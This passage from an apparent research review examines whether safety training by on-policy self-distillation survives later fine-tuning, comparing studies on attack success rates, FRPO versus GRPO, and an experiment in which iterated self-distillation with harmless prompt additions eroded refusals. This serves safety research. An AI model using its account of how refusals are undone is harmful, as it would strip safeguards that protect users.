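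ΔASR can be misleading when models start from different levels of safety. The researchers also distilled SafeLM's safety into a vision-language model and then trained it on science questions. The science training raised its ASR from 0% to 8.8%, compared with a rise from 0% to 33.3% for the model given conventional safety fine-tuning. The ASR of the same model without added safety training fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Its ΔASR of −1.1 is the best of the three, although it gave harmful answers most often both before and after the science training.

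### How far the result applies to self-distillation

OPSA's teacher can only pass on safe behaviour that the student's starting model already had, so it lacks the kind of safety that SafeLM has. The closest match to OPSA is the last row of the table, where a teacher with ordinary safety training taught a student on the student's own text. Yet that student's ASR rose by 14.0 points, more than after ordinary safety training alone.

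The researchers conclude that lasting safety requires both on-policy training and a safety-pretrained teacher. This is discouraging for self-distillation but not decisive, because they did not test off-policy distillation from the teacher with ordinary safety training. A 25-point rise in ASR in that test would have shown that on-policy training still helps with this teacher, while a 14-point rise would have shown that it makes no difference.

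The teacher in the last row also differs from OPSA's in that it was trained to be safe rather than given an instruction in its prompt. SmolLM2 started as a base model with little tendency to refuse, whereas OPSA starts from models that already refuse many harmful requests. No published experiment appears to have compared on-policy and off-policy self-distillation for safety under the same later fine-tuning.

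### Two predictions

Without that experiment, reasonable arguments support two opposite predictions. The pessimistic one is that later fine-tuning easily undoes self-distillation. Fu and colleagues choose instructions that activate safety reasoning the model already has, and they find that OPSA's updates concentrate near the early tokens that determine whether the model complies. If safety rests on a small change at a few positions, a small change in the other direction could remove it, which is the usual worry about shallow alignment.

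The optimistic prediction is that correction on the student's own prefixes lasts longer than off-policy fine-tuning. Later training may again make the student more likely to start a response by complying, but a student that has practised recovering from such openings can still go on to refuse.

The optimistic prediction requires later fine-tuning to leave intact what the student learned from practice in recovery. In the earlier two-token example, the student that matched its teacher everywhere wrote "Sure, here" 4% of the time, and the one that had learned only the opening did so 9% of the time. Suppose that later fine-tuning raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.10 to 0.50 in both students and changes nothing else. The rates become 20% and 45%, so ΔASR is 16 points for the first student and 36 for the second. But if the later training also restores the probability of "here" after "Sure"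 to its original 0.90, both students end up at 45%.

A theoretical result weakens one step of the pessimistic argument. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider later training that moves a model's parameters by at most ε from their aligned values θ_s. They prove that

$$G(\theta) \le L\,\varepsilon + G(\theta_s)$$

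where G is the safety loss above its minimum and L measures how quickly that loss can change near θ_s. The size of the original safety update does not appear in the bound. A small update can last if safety changes slowly around the finished model, and a large one can disappear if it changes fast. However, this is only an upper limit on the damage, and it gives no reason to expect a smaller L after on-policy training. Their experiments used general instructions in place of safety data, so they offer little evidence about refusals.

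### On-policy reinforcement learning also fades

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* that training on a model's own answers, as GRPO does, is not enough to make safety last. They trained several models for safety with GRPO, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with settings ranging from mild to aggressive. The safety reward fell as the models moved further from their starting probabilities, though larger models kept more of it.

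They then changed the objective so that it would anticipate later training. Their method, FRPO (Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization), maximises the reward that the worst model within a given KL distance would still earn. For an answer's reward r and a setting λ, this leads to replacing the average reward with

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

which gives extra weight to the worst answers. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are equal, so GRPO has no preference between them. With λ = 0.2, the formula gives 0.9 for the first and 0.45 for the second. The second model is riskier because later fine-tuning only has to make an existing bad answer more common.

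Sabbaghi and colleagues used FRPO or GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. After later training on GSM8K or on general instructions, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. The GSM8K training raised Mistral's accuracy on that benchmark from 48.7% to 56.2% after FRPO and from 48.4% to 55.5% after GRPO, so the FRPO model had not kept more of its refusals simply by learning less. In a separate experiment on mathematics, fine-tuning on code lowered a GRPO-trained model's accuracy from 73.0% to 42.3%, while an FRPO-trained model's accuracy fell only to 64.5%.

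Both methods train on the model's own answers, so the difference in durability came from the objective. The main comparisons therefore show that on-policy training is not enough to make safety last through later fine-tuning. However, they include no model that learned safety by SFT on the same requests, so they do not show whether GRPO's safety fades faster or slower than off-policy safety.

On balance, the evidence favours the pessimistic prediction for OPSA. The SafeLM result suggests that correction on the student's own prefixes can last, but the benefit has appeared only with a teacher whose safety was unusually durable. With an ordinary teacher, on-policy training gave no visible advantage.

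### Later fine-tuning on rewritten answers

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, suspected that fine-tuning damages a model because the training answers differ from what the model would write itself. They had the model rewrite each answer in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten answers. For mathematics problems, they kept the original answer whenever the rewritten one reached a different result. Like ThinkSafe, this method is off-policy.

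The test used Llama-2-7B-chat with small add-on matrices. Before fine-tuning, the model gave safe answers to 99.8% of plain harmful requests and 88.9% of requests with an adversarial suffix. The table shows how these rates changed with the training data. The first four datasets contain general instructions, and the last three cover mathematics, programming and software functions.

| Later training data | Plain requests, original answers | Plain requests, rewritten answers | With suffix, original answers | With suffix, rewritten answers |
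|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 86.5% | 96.2% | 52.7% | 86.2% |
| Dolly | 81.7% | 96.4% | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| LIMA | 81.4% | 94.4% | 58.1% | 78.1% |
| OpenHermes | 91.5% | 96.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 87.1% | 54.8% | 65.6% |
| MagiCoder | 96.7% | 97.9% | 83.7% | 88.7% |
| OpenFunctions | 98.3% | 99.2% | 87.3% | 94.4% |

Rewriting the training answers helped in every case, but much less on GSM8K than on general instructions. On plain requests, it prevented about four fifths of the damage from training on Dolly and just over a quarter of the damage from training on GSM8K. Rewriting did not lower GSM8K accuracy, which was 34.4% after training on rewritten answers and 31.9% after training on the originals.

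Yang and colleagues' results are still some of the clearest evidence that training a model on its own text protects its safety, but their safety measure is crude. They checked answers for keywords, so a refusal in unusual words could count as unsafe, and a harmful answer containing an apology could count as safe. Llama-2 is also an old model and does not reason at length.

### Fresh answers during later training

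Newer methods of self-distilled fine-tuning sample fresh answers from the student, but their main tests measure general ability instead of refusals. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, on-policy self-distillation left all four models less accurate than SFT did, by 2 to 29 points averaged over four new tasks. A model that keeps its refusals in a future safety test may therefore do so only because it has barely learned the new task.

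*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, such as correct answers in mathematics, maintained or improved safety on five sets of harmful prompts. It compares the resulting models with two that other groups had trained with SFT, including s1.1-32B, on which Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax. The reinforcement-learning models were trained on different data from the SFT models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy training.

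Their theoretical argument treats each answer as following one of several paths. Path r has a success rate g(r) and a safety rate s(r), and training makes successful paths more common by a factor w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its start. The change in safety is then at most

$$\frac{|\text{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with the covariance and average taken over the starting model's paths. Suppose two paths are equally likely, one always succeeds and the other always fails, and β is 1. If both are safe 90% of the time, training leaves safety at 90%. If the successful path is safe 80% of the time and the other always, safety falls to 85.4%.

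The argument treats each request separately. Mathematics training does not reward any answer to a request for a phishing email, so by this reasoning the model's answer to that request should not change. This leaves out the main danger, which is that a real network uses the same parameters to answer mathematics problems and harmful requests, so mathematics training can damage refusals.

The reward used in later fine-tuning also affects how much safety a model keeps. When Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to make their safety-trained models more helpful, the models lost some of their safety, even though they again trained on their own answers.

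### Self-distillation that weakens refusals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a model's own data can be harmful. They started with two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and 20 harmful requests that both already handled safely. The teacher was always the latest version of the student, with a short, harmless addition to its prompt, such as a word of praise. They trained the models both on-policy, using the student's answers and reverse KL, and off-policy, using the teacher's answers and forward KL.

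After off-policy training with the word of praise, compliance with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97% on Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% on Phi-4. On-policy training with the same word raised it to between 47% and 57%. On-policy training with an irrelevant remark about owls raised it to 73% on Qwen3. Training with feedback from a simulated user who was instructed to accept refusals raised Qwen3's compliance to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy.

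These figures are close to a worst case, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues picked the checkpoint at which the model had become most harmful on a separate set of requests, excluding checkpoints where more than 5% of the answers were nonsense. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the effect, but harmless prompts that the researchers had selected to cause it raised compliance to 83% off-policy and 53% on-policy on Qwen3, and to 70% either way on Phi-4.

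They suspect that the added words slightly change the first few tokens of an answer and that repeated training amplifies the change. Suppose the added words raise the odds of a compliant opening by 10%, and the student fully matches its teacher in each round. With a fixed teacher, the probability of such an opening would rise from 0.1% to 0.11% and stay there. If the student becomes the teacher after each round, the odds grow by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, in 50 rounds, and the probability reaches about 10%.

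OPSA avoids both parts of this mechanism because its teacher never changes and its instruction for harmful requests favours refusal. The control in these experiments was an instruction not to help, which lowered harmfulness or left it about the same. PolicyAlign also uses a context that favours safety, but its teacher slowly changes along with the student. The danger is greater when a model is later self-distilled for another purpose, with a changing teacher and a context unrelated to safety.

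On-policy training mostly did less damage here. This may be due to fresh rollouts, but the choice of KL may also explain it. Forward KL raises the probability of rare tokens faster than reverse KL does, and compliant openings are rare in a model that refuses.

### An experiment to decide between the predictions

The experiment that would settle the first question is affordable on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

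1. **Safety training.** Train each model in three ways: OPSA on fresh rollouts, the same loss and teacher on fixed answers that the teacher wrote, and ordinary SFT on those fixed answers. Otherwise follow the earlier checklist for a fair comparison, with three random seeds for each method.
2. **Matched starting points.** Choose checkpoints whose ASR differs by less than one point on a separate set of requests, with similar over-refusal. Test recovery from a forced opening at this stage too, but do not match the models on it, because better recovery is the advantage that the optimistic prediction assumes.
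3. **Later data.** Fine-tune every model on identical examples in the same order. Use one set of mathematics problems, one of general instructions, and one in which a small share of the answers is unsafe. People or an unrelated model should write the answers, so that the data do not favour any of the students.
4. **Budgets and seeds.** Measure each model after, say, 100, 500 and 2,000 updates, at a constant learning rate, and repeat the later training with three seeds. Three methods, three safety seeds, three datasets and three later seeds make 81 later runs per starting model.
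5. **Measurements.** Report ASR before and after, along with ΔASR, over-refusal, accuracy on the later task and the KL divergence from the model before later training.

Sabbaghi and colleagues provide a guide to the range of budgets by comparing 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate, number of passes and trainable parameters. Most combinations moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token. Beyond 0.3, the model's helpfulness collapsed, so differences in safety past that point are weak evidence about normal use.

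The number of test requests also affects how small a gap can be detected. With 500 requests and an ASR near 10%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.9 points. One pair of models would be enough to detect a 10-point gap, like the one between SafeLM's two students, but detecting a 3-point gap would need the repeated runs.

The optimistic prediction would hold for self-distillation if students trained on fresh rollouts had a lower attack success rate than students trained on fixed answers with the same loss, at equal accuracy on the later task. If both groups lost safety at the same rate, fresh rollouts would not make safety more durable, even if they improved it at release. Training two more groups with a safety-pretrained teacher, one on-policy and one off-policy, would show whether the teacher limits durability.
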